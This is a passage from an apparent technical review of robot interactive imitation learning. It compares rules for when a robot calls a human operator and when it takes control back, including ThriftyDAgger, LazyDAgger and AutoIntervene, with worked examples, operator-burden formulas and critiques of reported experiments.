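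This remedy assumes that the novelty score is high wherever the value estimate is unreliable. In ThriftyDAgger, the score comes from policy networks trained only on the operator's actions, while the value network is also trained on the robot's own runs, so a state can be covered by one set of training data but not the other.

A bigger limitation is that the check covers only the current state. In the three-state example, it might trigger a call in C. But A and B are familiar, so they pass the check, and the rule keeps using the false risk of about 20%. The operator may still get a call, but without the early warning a risk estimate is supposed to provide.

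Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, deal with this by making novelty part of the value. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so the drive looked harmless. Their solution is to treat very uncertain predictions as failures:

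safety margin = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

Here ℓ(z) is the learned margin for predicted state z, and it is negative for a known kind of failure. The uncertainty u comes from an ensemble of prediction networks, ε is the most uncertainty allowed, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the resulting margin is negative even if the state looks safe. Bootstrapping then carries the low value back to earlier states. In the ring example, C would count as a failure, and its low value would reach B and A, so the robot could call a human early.

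The drawback is that harmless unfamiliar states also count as failures, and these false alarms spread back to earlier states just as real ones do. Seo and colleagues' value is low when no available action would keep the robot safe, whereas a switching rule needs an estimate of whether the current policy will fail. A poor policy can fail in a state where a better one would be safe. Their system also has a learned backup policy to take over, so it doesn't need a person to respond.

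### One step of agreement

While the operator is in control, ThriftyDAgger compares the operator's action with the one the robot proposes. Hoque and colleagues treat close agreement as a sign that the robot is in a familiar region where its Q-values can be trusted.

Agreement between the robot and the operator is some evidence that the value estimate can be trusted. If the robot proposes nearly the same action as the operator, the Q-value is at least for an action that people take in that state. But the value also depends on everything that happens afterwards. Even if the robot lowers the ring exactly as the operator does in A and B, it will still fail in C. Suppose a robot has 50 steps to go, and each has an independent 98% chance of being in a familiar state. The chance that all 50 are familiar is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

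Agreement with the operator also tests the policy network, while the error may be in the value network. The robot can also agree by chance, as Menda and colleagues found with their pendulum. Waiting for several steps of agreement would make a chance match less likely, but the robot would be following the operator's path during those steps. After it regains control, its own small errors might lead it to different states.

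### Making the estimate pessimistic

Several methods lower the value estimate wherever the data are thin. With two value networks, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, rank possible actions by

score = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − λ |Q₁ − Q₂|

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the networks output 0.9 and 0.5 for the robot's action in C and λ is 1, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Using this score in the bootstrapped target would bring B and A down to about 0.3 as well. But if both networks output 0.8, the score stays at 0.8. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can't reveal an error the networks share, and they add a fixed minimum to their uncertainty measure for this reason. Shared errors are likely when all the networks learn from the same data. If the data contain no failures, for example, every network will tend to be optimistic.

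Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't depend on disagreement. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Training therefore pushes down the values of actions the policy would choose and pushes up the values of actions in the data. Where the two coincide, the effects cancel. If the Q-function is a simple table and the rest of the loss is half the squared error, the result is

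Q(s, a) = target − α ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose α is 0.05 and the policy always chooses an action that makes up 20% of the data. Its value drops by 0.05 × (5 − 1), or 0.2. For an action that makes up 80% of the data, the drop is only about 0.01.

This method suits state C, where the data contain the operator's action but not the robot's. It helps less with a ring in a corner that never appears in the data, because the penalty applies only in recorded states. It also treats unrecorded actions as suspect, so it penalises a robot that has found a good alternative. That mistake can be hard to correct, because the robot calls for help and the operator takes over before the alternative can be tested.

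*FAR* (2026) describes a system that lets a robot learn from a failed attempt and try again. Ordinary value networks tend to overestimate in the unfamiliar states that follow a failure, so the system uses implicit Q-learning, which avoids many guesses about unseen actions by learning values mainly from actions in the data. However, implicit Q-learning estimates how well the better recorded actions would do, so it can understate the risk if the robot's own policy chooses worse actions.

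### Which failures to add

A more direct remedy is to collect the missing failures. Xu and colleagues compared two ways to do this for Cosmos Policy. One added 140 failures from the policy's own new runs. The other added 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations, so that a good and a bad series of actions began the same way. Both also added the same 580 successful altered runs.

| Training data | Failing actions valued above 0.5 | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions |
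|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 79% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| With the policy's own failures | 67% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| With altered demonstrations | 47% | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Training on the policy's own failures mostly lowered the model's value estimates for everything, while training on altered demonstrations taught it to distinguish good actions from bad ones. However, the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration, so the comparison favours the altered demonstrations.

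After longer training with a larger set of altered failures, the share of failing actions valued above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run with the lowest share, the area under the ROC curve rose from 50% to 74%, but false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%. The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The area under the curve reached 63% on the Spatial set and 59% on the Object set, but stayed at 49% on LIBERO-10.

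Adding failures to the training data requires someone to cause them safely and label them correctly. Deng and colleagues used an automatic success detector that was right 97% of the time in simulation after extra training, but only 83% of the time on a real robot without that training.

### Recalibrating afterwards

It is also possible to leave the value network alone and correct its output. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), van der Laan and Kallus call an estimate v calibrated if

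v(s) = average of r + γ v(s′), over all states with the same estimate

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state under the policy. To correct an estimate, they group states with similar values and replace each group's value with the average of its one-step targets. If a group has a value of 0.8 and its targets average 0.6, the new value is 0.6. This changes the targets of other groups, so they repeat the process.

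The average error of the estimate is then at most

√C / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + information error)

The information error remains because the method can't separate states that started with the same value. If a safe state and a state with a wedged ring both start at 0.8, they get the same new value. C measures coverage and is large if the policy often visits states that are rare in the calibration data. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ThriftyDAgger's 0.9999, where the worst-case guarantee is very weak.

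Recalibration would not help in the three-state example without new data. The estimates for A and B already match their one-step targets exactly, so they are calibrated by this standard. The error is in the estimate for C, and the data contain no robot action from C.

The method can still make an estimate more consistent where the data are good. Van der Laan and Kallus tested it on recorded data from a simulated hopping robot, and the calibration error fell by 21%. But the squared difference from the one-step targets hardly changed, and the error in the estimated value of whole policies fell by only 2%.

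### Is a correct ranking enough?

Hoque and colleagues' point that Q only has to separate risky states from others also responds to many of these objections. An example with invented numbers shows when this response works.

| State | True risk | Estimate that is half the true risk | Estimate that is wrong only in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in open air | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Ring off-centre above the cylinder | 30% | 15% | 30% |
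| Ring in an unfamiliar corner | 90% | 45% | 3% |

The estimate in the third column is wrong in every state, but with a threshold of 10% the robot still calls a human in the right states. A rule that calls a human in a fixed share of states, starting with the riskiest, would also work, since halving every risk doesn't change the order. For the same reason, recalibrating the estimates without changing their order wouldn't improve such a rule.

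There is some evidence that inaccurate value estimates can still track true values. In one test by Deng and colleagues, the estimates were off by 22%, but their correlation with the policies' true values was still 0.83. That test compared whole policies, all trained in the same way, so the data probably covered their actions well.

The reply fails when the size of the error depends on how unfamiliar the state is, as in the last column. Any threshold low enough to flag the corner also flags the ring in open air. When Deng and colleagues added the random policy to a ranking of trained ones, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.54 on the Spatial tasks. The world model that Xu and colleagues tested barely ranked failing actions below successful ones, even though most of the test cases began from demonstrations in its training data.

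Ranking states correctly by risk is also not enough if the rule has to weigh the risk against the operator's time. If a call is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, a robot using the estimate in the third column would fail to call the operator for the off-centre ring, which has an estimated risk of 15% but a true risk of 30%.

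## Returning control to the robot

A rule for returning control can use better information than a rule for handing it over, because the robot can observe the operator's actions instead of having to predict them. While the operator is in control, the policy can keep computing its own proposals in the background, as in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), while the robot carries out only the operator's actions. The robot then knows both its proposed action aᵣ and the operator's action aₒ, and can measure the disagreement ‖aᵣ − aₒ‖² at each step.

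### Operator burden

A return that comes too soon means another call, and each call costs the operator time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define operator burden as

B = L · C + D

C is the number of switches in an episode, counting both directions, and D is the number of actions the operator takes. L is the latency of one switch, in units of the time one action takes. It includes the time the operator needs to stop other work, reach the controls and work out what is going on. L is much larger than 1 if the operator has to walk over to the robot.

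Each intervention involves two switches, one at the start and one at the end. An operator who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20. An operator who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20. Both operators take 20 actions, but if L is 5, their burdens are 120 and 40.

The formula assumes that the task can wait during the handover. *CubeDAgger* points out that this assumption fails for fast-moving systems, where the operator's correction comes late and the sudden change in commands can destabilise the robot. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay is longer than the time it can safely continue.

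### LazyDAgger

SafeDAgger uses its safety network in both directions. It returns control as soon as the network predicts a small disagreement, and if the prediction is wrong, the operator may have made only one or two corrections. LazyDAgger keeps the same kind of handover but makes two changes to what follows:

- The robot measures the disagreement while the operator acts, and it takes control back only when the disagreement falls below a stricter threshold than the one for the handover.
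- The robot adds random noise to the operator's actions before carrying them out, but stores the original actions as training data. The noise takes the robot to more of the states near the trouble spot, so the policy sees more examples of how to recover.

The gap between the two thresholds creates hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C. Suppose the disagreement over eight steps is 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With a single threshold of 0.5 and perfect predictions, the operator acts at steps 2 and 4, for a burden of 4L + 2. With a return threshold of 0.2, the operator acts from step 2 to step 7, when the measured disagreement falls below 0.2, for a burden of 2L + 6. In this example, hysteresis saves the operator time only if L is above 2.

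Hoque and colleagues call this break-even point the cutoff latency. It is the number of extra operator actions divided by the number of switches saved. They compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots:

| Robot | Reduction in switches | Cutoff latency |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

A step in these simulators lasts at most a twentieth of a second, so 7.6 steps take less than half a second, too little time for any person to take over. The operator here was instead an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which had no other work to interrupt and acted more consistently than a person would. The burden figures for Ant are also not a like-for-like comparison, because SafeDAgger used much less help there and its policy performed worse.

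Hysteresis may not be the main reason for LazyDAgger's success. The policies generally did worse without the noise. They also generally did worse when the robot used predicted rather than measured disagreement to decide when to take back control, except on Walker2D, where predictions worked about as well. By contrast, changing the return threshold had less effect than changing the handover threshold. Hysteresis also can't prevent every quick reversal in LazyDAgger, because the two thresholds apply to different scores. Even if the measured disagreement is almost zero, the network may wrongly predict a large disagreement at the next step, causing the robot to call the operator back.

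### Folding fabric with a real operator

Hoque and colleagues also tested the switching rules on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled piece of fabric, align it and fold it into a triangle. A person helped by clicking and dragging on an image to show where the robot should pick up the fabric and how far to pull it. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not keep learning during the test. Each version had ten trials.

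| | Policy alone | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with fabric aligned | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Trials completed | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | – | 53 | 21 |
| Operator actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

The operator's burden is 53L + 34 under SafeDAgger's rule and 21L + 43 under LazyDAgger's, so LazyDAgger's is lower when L is above 9/32, or about 0.28. Since each action is a complete pick and pull, a switch probably takes at least as long as one action. With L = 1, the operator spends 87 time units for two completed trials under SafeDAgger's rule and 64 for eight under LazyDAgger's.

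In this test, the handover and return thresholds were equal and the robot added no noise, so the improvement came mainly from measuring the disagreement instead of predicting it. Some of the improvement may reflect more human work, since the operator took 48% of all actions under LazyDAgger's rule and 24% under SafeDAgger's. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot made progress too slowly between short interventions and ran out of its 15 allowed actions. In the other three, and in both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't call the operator when it should have, which a better return rule can't fix.

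### When the operator and the policy keep disagreeing

If the operator and the policy would solve the task differently, the measured disagreement may never become small. In the earlier example of the post, an operator who goes left will keep disagreeing with a policy that would go right, even though the policy could finish the task. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* that people's actions vary too much for disagreement to be a reliable signal.

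In a test in *AutoIntervene*, the researchers moved a box 5 cm as a robot was about to open its lid. After the grasp failed, the operator had to put the box back and guide the gripper to the lid. The LazyDAgger rule never returned control to the robot, because the policy's proposed actions stayed far from the operator's throughout the recovery.

Biré and colleagues base the return on novelty instead. Their method, RND-DAgger, uses the same kind of two-network score as FIPER and returns control after a waiting period of a set number of consecutive familiar steps. On HalfCheetah, removing the waiting period raised the number of switches from 708 to 1,985, while the policy performed about equally well. A waiting period can also be too strict. When they added one to LazyDAgger on the same task, the expert kept control throughout every episode.

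The better signal depended on the task. When the experts were programs, LazyDAgger needed 312 switches on HalfCheetah, fewer than RND-DAgger, but 3,437 in a racing game where RND-DAgger needed 368. Biré and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to the consistency of its expert. Consistency may be only part of the explanation, because the racing expert was also a program.

Hysteresis can work with states as well as actions. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes a "tube" around the states that an expert is likely to visit at each moment of the task. In a small navigation example, the expert took over when the robot was more than 0.7 of the way from the tube's centre to its edge, and returned control when the robot was within 0.2. In the paper's simulations, this method needed fewer switches than LazyDAgger and depended less on the exact thresholds. However, it has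 to match the current state to a moment in the task, which would be harder after a rescue of unpredictable length.

### AutoIntervene: comparing the proposal with past successes

Action chunks complicate the return of control, because a chunk planned before the rescue may no longer fit the robot's state. In *I3L* (2026), the robot holds still until the policy has produced a new plan from the corrected state. These hold commands must not count as the policy's proposals, or the robot would measure a disagreement that doesn't exist.

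*AutoIntervene*, published in August 2026, describes a switching rule for policies that use action chunks. It compares the policy's proposal with what worked before in similar situations, and the operator's current action plays no part. The system stores a memory of image-action pairs from all the runs used to train the policy. Each entry contains the views from three cameras, in encoded form, and the next 40 recorded actions. The check works like this:

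1. The system finds up to 16 entries that look most like the current camera views. An entry's similarity is that of its worst-matching view, so a good match from one camera can't hide a mismatch in another.
2. For each of the robot's two arms, it finds the three entries whose actions are closest to the policy's proposal.
3. The arm with the larger average distance determines the action risk. The average visual similarity of that arm's three entries is called visual support.
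4. The proposal passes if visual support is high enough and the action risk, averaged over up to five recent checks, is low enough.

Because the system looks for the closest actions, a policy that goes to the right of the post can pass the check if some of the stored runs did too. It will probably fail if they all went left.

While the policy acts, the system searches only the current phase of the task, using short windows in up to 16 stored runs. These windows can move forward but not back. The search is limited this way because a scene can look the same in two phases but need different actions, as a closed box may before and after packing. An operator may undo or complete a step, so the system searches the whole memory before returning control to the policy.

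Each direction also has its own thresholds, which the researchers set using six demonstrations that were not in the memory. The handover cutoff for each score marks the worst 5% of its values on those demonstrations. The return cutoff marks the worst 30%, which makes the return test stricter. The system hands control to the operator only after two consecutive failed checks, and returns it only after two consecutive passes. It checks five times a second while the policy acts and 30 times a second while the operator acts. Two passes can come a thirtieth of a second apart, so the requirement filters out a momentary glitch, but a recovery that lasts only half a second can still return control to the robot.

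The researchers tested AutoIntervene on nine tasks with a real two-armed robot. Each initial policy learned from 30 demonstrations and then trained further on segments of operator control. The table shows how often the policies succeeded without help in 25 trials per task, after two rounds of further training for the first seven tasks and three for the last two. The times are the extra seconds of recorded operator control. "Extra demonstrations" means training on ten additional complete demonstrations instead of those segments.

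| Task | Initial policy | Extra demonstrations | Manual switching | AutoIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg disassembly | 16% | 60%, 679 s | 56%, 287 s | 72%, 127 s |
| Potato transfer | 44% | 64%, 179 s | 80%, 74 s | 76%, 50 s |
| Towel folding | 56% | 68%, 334 s | 100%, 145 s | 96%, 140 s |
| Towel bagging | 24% | 40%, 776 s | 36%, 267 s | 60%, 171 s |
| Lidded box packing | 8% | 60%, 450 s | 92%, 247 s | 100%, 130 s |
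| Plant sorting | 24% | 32%, 243 s | 56%, 157 s | 72%, 129 s |
| Towel box packing | 44% | 68%, 598 s | 60%, 83 s | 84%, 112 s |
| Average of these seven | 31% | 56%, 466 s | 69%, 180 s | 80%, 123 s |
| Two-towel box packing | 28% | 52% | – | 88% |
| Towels-and-cable bagging | 8% | 28% | – | 48% |

AutoIntervene did better than manual switching on five of the seven tasks and was behind by a single trial on the other two. It took more operator time only on towel box packing. That comparison is uncertain because the reported first-round times for towel box packing are identical to those for towel folding under both methods, which may be a copying error. The times also cover only the D part of operator burden. They leave out the burden of switching, and of watching the robot when a person decides when to step in.

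In the test with the moved box, AutoIntervene made every handover and return at the right time, and it never called the human during ten undisturbed runs. The same team designed the system and the test, which covered only one kind of disturbance. Without the visual support check, the robot never called the human. Removing the action risk check mainly affected returns, only 56% of which came at the right time.

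### Returning too early or too late

If control returns before the robot is out of trouble, the robot soon has to ask for help again. RND-DAgger returned control too early in the moved-box test. It used the same novelty threshold to request help and to return control, so a small rise in the score after a return sent control straight back to the operator. With a waiting period of 5 steps, none of its returns came at the right time. With 30 steps, it made 75% of the returns it should have made, but only 12% of all its returns were correct. The longer wait postponed many of the bad returns without preventing them. ThriftyDAgger requires low estimated risk as well as action agreement before it returns control.

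Returning control late wastes the operator's time and can weaken the training data. People may keep control after the robot has recovered, so the recordings include things the policy can already do. *AutoIntervene* gives this as a reason manual switching did worse. In that study, a third of the examples in each training round came from the new recordings. If a rescue takes 30 steps and the operator then returns control immediately, a third of the training examples show the rescue. If the operator keeps control for another 70 steps, only 10% do. The experiment doesn't show how much returning control late matters, because the two methods also differed in when the operator took over.

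In Zhao and colleagues' work, the expert always finishes the episode. They measured the share of the expert's recorded actions that both belonged to the part of the task the policy needed to learn and stayed close to a successful reference run. With π0.5, their method's share averaged only about 52% across 11 simulated tasks. It was still the highest of the four methods compared on ten of the tasks, and a higher share usually went with a better retrained policy.

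Zhao and colleagues also use the start of each rescue to improve the timing of later handovers. If the expert first has to reverse the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, so the system lowers the handover threshold. If there is no such reversal and the policy would have acted much like the expert, the call probably came too early, and the system raises the threshold. The rule is

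new threshold = old threshold × e^(−βy)

where y is 1 for a late call, −1 for an early one and 0 if the evidence is unclear. With β = 0.1, for example, a late call lowers the threshold by about 10%. On the two tasks where they tested this adjustment, it improved the retrained policy.

A long rescue can also distort a value estimate, as with the ring caught on the rim. *ReF-HIL* (2026) warns that a success after a rescue can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes. Returning control quickly doesn't remove this problem, because the robot's later success may still depend on the rescue. The training data has to record who was in control at each step.

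During training, the operator can avoid returning control to the robot. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator moves the robot back to a familiar state, completes the current subtask and then ends the episode. Ending it there avoids collecting data on later subtasks from states that neither the policy nor the operator would have reached alone. Moving the robot back also teaches the policy to back up and try again, which ordinary demonstrations seldom show. Hu and colleagues found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in a study of DROID, a large robot dataset. In deployment, the operator can't simply stop after a rescue, because either the robot or the operator still has to finish the task, such as hanging a shirt on a rack, one of the tasks in *RaC*.

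## Combining novelty and failure risk in one rule: ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger combines novelty, failure risk and action disagreement. The robot calls the operator when novelty or failure risk is high, and it takes control back when action disagreement and failure risk are both low. Hoque and colleagues designed the rule for training, but it can also run afterward.

### The full algorithm

1. The operator demonstrates the task, 30 times in the ring experiment. These steps form the operator's dataset.
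2. Five small networks learn to copy the operator by behaviour cloning. Each one trains on its own random resample of the data. Together they form the policy.
3. The policy runs without help. These steps form the robot's dataset.
4. The Q-function trains on both datasets. Failure risk is one minus its output.
5. The computer sets four thresholds from past scores.
6. A new episode starts with the robot in control. At each step, the robot calls the operator if novelty > δₕ or risk > βₕ.
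7. While the operator acts, the computer compares each action with the one the policy proposes. The robot takes over from the next step if disagreement < δᵣ and risk < βᵣ.
8. After the episode, the new steps join the dataset of whoever took them. The policy trains again on the operator's dataset only, the Q-function trains on both, and the computer resets the thresholds. The process then goes back to step 6.

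ThriftyDAgger measures novelty as the variance of the five networks' actions, averaged over the action's dimensions. Risk affects the decision to hand control to the operator only in states where novelty has not already triggered a handover. When deciding whether to return control to the robot, ThriftyDAgger replaces the novelty test with a test of whether the robot's action agrees with the operator's.

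The Q-function also learns from new unaided runs during training. Hoque and colleagues balanced its training batches so that 10% of the transitions contained a goal state.

### One episode, step by step

The scores and thresholds in this example are invented. The robot calls for help if novelty exceeds 0.030 or risk exceeds 0.60. It takes control back if disagreement is below 0.010 and risk is below 0.25.

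| Step | What happens | Novelty | Risk | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper sets off towards the ring | 0.008 | 0.30 | – | Robot continues |
| 24 | The gripper has closed on nothing and is rising | 0.041 | 0.45 | – | Handover, because of novelty |
| 33 | The operator lowers the open gripper over the ring | – | 0.38 | 0.006 | Operator continues |
| 40 | The gripper holds the ring firmly | – | 0.20 | 0.004 | Return; robot acts from step 41 |
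| 70 | The ring is wedged against the cylinder | 0.012 | 0.72 | – | Handover, because of risk |
| 82 | The operator has centred the ring above the cylinder | – | 0.12 | 0.005 | Return; robot acts from step 83 |
| 90 | The ring is on the cylinder | – | – | – | Episode ends |

At step 33, the robot would do nearly the same thing as the operator, and a risk of 0.38 would not have been high enough to call the operator. But it is too high to return control to the robot, so the operator completes the grasp. The episode adds 30 steps to the operator's dataset and 60 to the robot's.

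The two handovers resemble real ones shown on the ThriftyDAgger project page. In an early training episode, the robot missed a grasp and called the human because the state was novel. In another, the ring started in an awkward position and the robot called because the risk of failure was high.

### How a budget becomes four thresholds

The user chooses one number, α, the share of steps at which the robot should call for help. Hoque and colleagues used 1%. The novelty threshold δₕ is then the 99th percentile of the novelty scores for states the robot has visited, and the risk threshold βₕ is the 99th percentile of their risk scores. With 5,000 past states, 50 would score above each threshold.

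The return thresholds don't depend on α. The risk threshold βᵣ is the median of the same risk scores, so the operator keeps control until the risk is lower than it was in half of the robot's past states. The disagreement threshold δᵣ is the average disagreement in states the operator has visited, measured after the policy has trained on them.

The 1% target applies to each of the two handover tests separately. The robot would call the human at 1% of steps if the tests always flagged the same states, and at 2% if they never did. Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, or 1.94% in total. Their training totals give a lower rate of 1.4%, from 84 calls in 5,847 robot-controlled steps. The two rates would be consistent if some calls crossed both thresholds and were counted twice in the 1.94%.

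Setting the threshold at a percentile of past scores doesn't guarantee how often the robot will ask for help in the future. If the robot reaches a new kind of state, far more than 1% of its steps may exceed the threshold. But risky steps tend to come in runs, and one handover can deal with a whole run.

The budget also limits the number of calls but not their length. With a 1% budget, the operator took 4,153 of the 10,000 steps in the ring experiment, or 42%. Hoque and colleagues reason that if each switch takes long enough, the operator's burden depends mostly on the number of switches.

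Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, object that the budget ignores how well the robot performs. AIM's threshold has the same weakness.

### Ring threading and cable routing

In the ring experiment, a person controlled the simulated arm with a keyboard, and the simulation paused until the person pressed a key. Each interactive method started with the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. The calls and operator actions in the table are totals for training and exclude the demonstrations.

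| Method | Successes without help | Successes with help | Calls | Operator actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (45 demonstrations) | 24/100 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 87 | 936 |
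| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 84 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy did better without help than HG-DAgger's, although HG-DAgger let a person choose when to step in. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 64% to 81% for ThriftyDAgger and 47% to 66% for HG-DAgger, and the interval for the difference is about 3 to 28 percentage points. All the success-rate intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The totals match a single training run per method, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

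With help, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials, but the interval for its success rate is 84% to 100%, so it could still fail as often as about one time in six. HG-DAgger also succeeded in all 20.

Hoque and colleagues then tested the methods on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs using only small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 training steps, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15. The 95% confidence intervals are 55% to 93% and 42% to 85%, so the two extra successes are weak evidence that ThriftyDAgger is better. A policy trained only on the demonstrations failed all 15 trials.

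With human help, each method succeeded in all 15 of its trials (interval 80% to 100%). Each needed six interventions, but the operator took 23 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 41 under HG-DAgger. In one trial, the robot called for help when the cable began to push against itself, then took back control once the operator had untangled the cable. The cable experiment did not include any other robot-gated method or either of the one-signal versions.

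### Ten people with three robots each

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, all doing the ring task. Under the robot-gated rules, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help at once, they waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants instead watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

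| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Operator actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average time a robot waited (steps) | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Time spent controlling a robot (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

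With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and the participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. This is stronger evidence for the switching rule than the training results, because all four methods started from a policy trained on 30 demonstrations, so extra training data is unlikely to explain the difference. ThriftyDAgger also used less of the operator's time here, with about 20 operator actions per completed task, compared with 43 for LazyDAgger.

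Ten people are enough to detect a difference this large. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the difference in completed tasks between ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger is 2.4 to 5.8. The savings in operator actions and time are smaller relative to the variation between people, so they are less certain.

Participants reported similar mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and more of both with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robots kept handing them control in very similar situations.

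### Better timing or more data?

ThriftyDAgger's policy may have done better in the ring experiment simply because it had more data. Its operator took 2.4 times as many training actions as HG-DAgger's, 2.7 times as many as SafeDAgger's and 4.2 times as many as LazyDAgger's. Behaviour cloning had 4,004 examples in all, compared with 6,840 for ThriftyDAgger.

SafeDAgger collected more operator data than LazyDAgger, but its policy succeeded half as often, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would stop every method at the same number of operator actions and then compare the policies.

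*MoE-DAgger* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a different switching rule. With nearly equal human control time, policies trained on takeovers triggered by the rule succeeded in 84% and 78% of 50 trials on two tasks, compared with 72% and 68% for human-triggered takeovers and 62% and 60% for randomly timed ones.

The main tables in Hoque and colleagues' paper also make the operator's effort hard to judge, because the averages cover only successful episodes. Hoque and colleagues excluded failed episodes because they run to the time limit, which inflates the counts, but the operator works during those episodes too. In the trials with help, the version without novelty appears to need only 2.5 operator actions per episode, but the totals imply about 16 in each of its eight failures.

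This choice can even reverse the ranking of two methods. In a second simulated task, stacking one cube on another, the robot called for help less often under ThriftyDAgger than under LazyDAgger in successful training episodes (1.33 times per episode against 1.81), but more often over all episodes (1.28 against 1.13). Dividing all the calls by the number of completed tasks seems fairer to both methods, and ThriftyDAgger does better by that measure, with 1.4 calls per completed task against 2.4.

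Whether ThriftyDAgger reduces the operator's total burden depends on how long a switch takes. If L is the time lost in going to the robot and back, measured in operator actions, then the training totals for the ring task are:

- ThriftyDAgger: 84L + 4,153
- SafeDAgger: 334L + 1,540
- HG-DAgger: 124L + 1,705
- LazyDAgger: 82L + 996

ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's if L is above about 10.5 actions, or around 21 seconds per call at the user study's pace of about two seconds per action. It is lower than HG-DAgger's only if L is above 61 actions, or about two minutes, though this leaves out the time HG-DAgger's operator spends watching. LazyDAgger's burden is lower than ThriftyDAgger's whatever L is, but LazyDAgger completed only 37 of its 67 training episodes, while ThriftyDAgger completed 76 of 86.

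Hoque and colleagues also chose the thresholds for SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger by hand. SafeDAgger's threshold marked about 20% of states as unsafe. A stricter or looser threshold might have improved either method.

These burden figures exclude the unaided runs that supply data for the risk estimate. Those runs take only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to reset the scene after each one, and the cable task needed five runs every 500 steps.

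### Does the rule need both signals?

Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal reduced the ThriftyDAgger policy's successes from 73 to 49 in 100 trials. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both signals are critical, but removing one also changed how much help the robot received.

Removing risk hardly changed the number of calls, which went from 84 to 87. But the average intervention fell from 49 operator actions to 11, because risk is also used to decide when to return control to the robot. The full version may have done better because using risk led to better-timed calls, or because the operator stayed longer and recorded more data. Testing one version that uses risk only for calls and another that uses it only for returns would help separate these explanations.

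Without the novelty test, the robot called the operator less often, and the operator took 38% fewer actions. Removing the test also reduced the budget, since one test at 1% flags fewer states than two tests at 1% each. A fairer comparison would raise this version's budget until the operator helped as much as in the full version.

In the cube-stacking experiment, removing novelty lowered the success rate more than removing risk did. The full version succeeded in 52 of 100 trials, the version without risk in 31, and the version without novelty in 8. A shortage of data can't explain why the version without novelty did worse, because it had 1,922 operator actions to learn from, more than twice the 841 that the version without risk had. HG-DAgger did about as well as the full version, with 56 successes and about two thirds as many operator actions.

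The case for including failure risk in the rule is weaker when the robot only has to succeed with human help. On the ring task with help available, the version without risk succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the full version in all 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The operator took 237 actions with the version without risk and 426 with the full version.

### Tests by other teams

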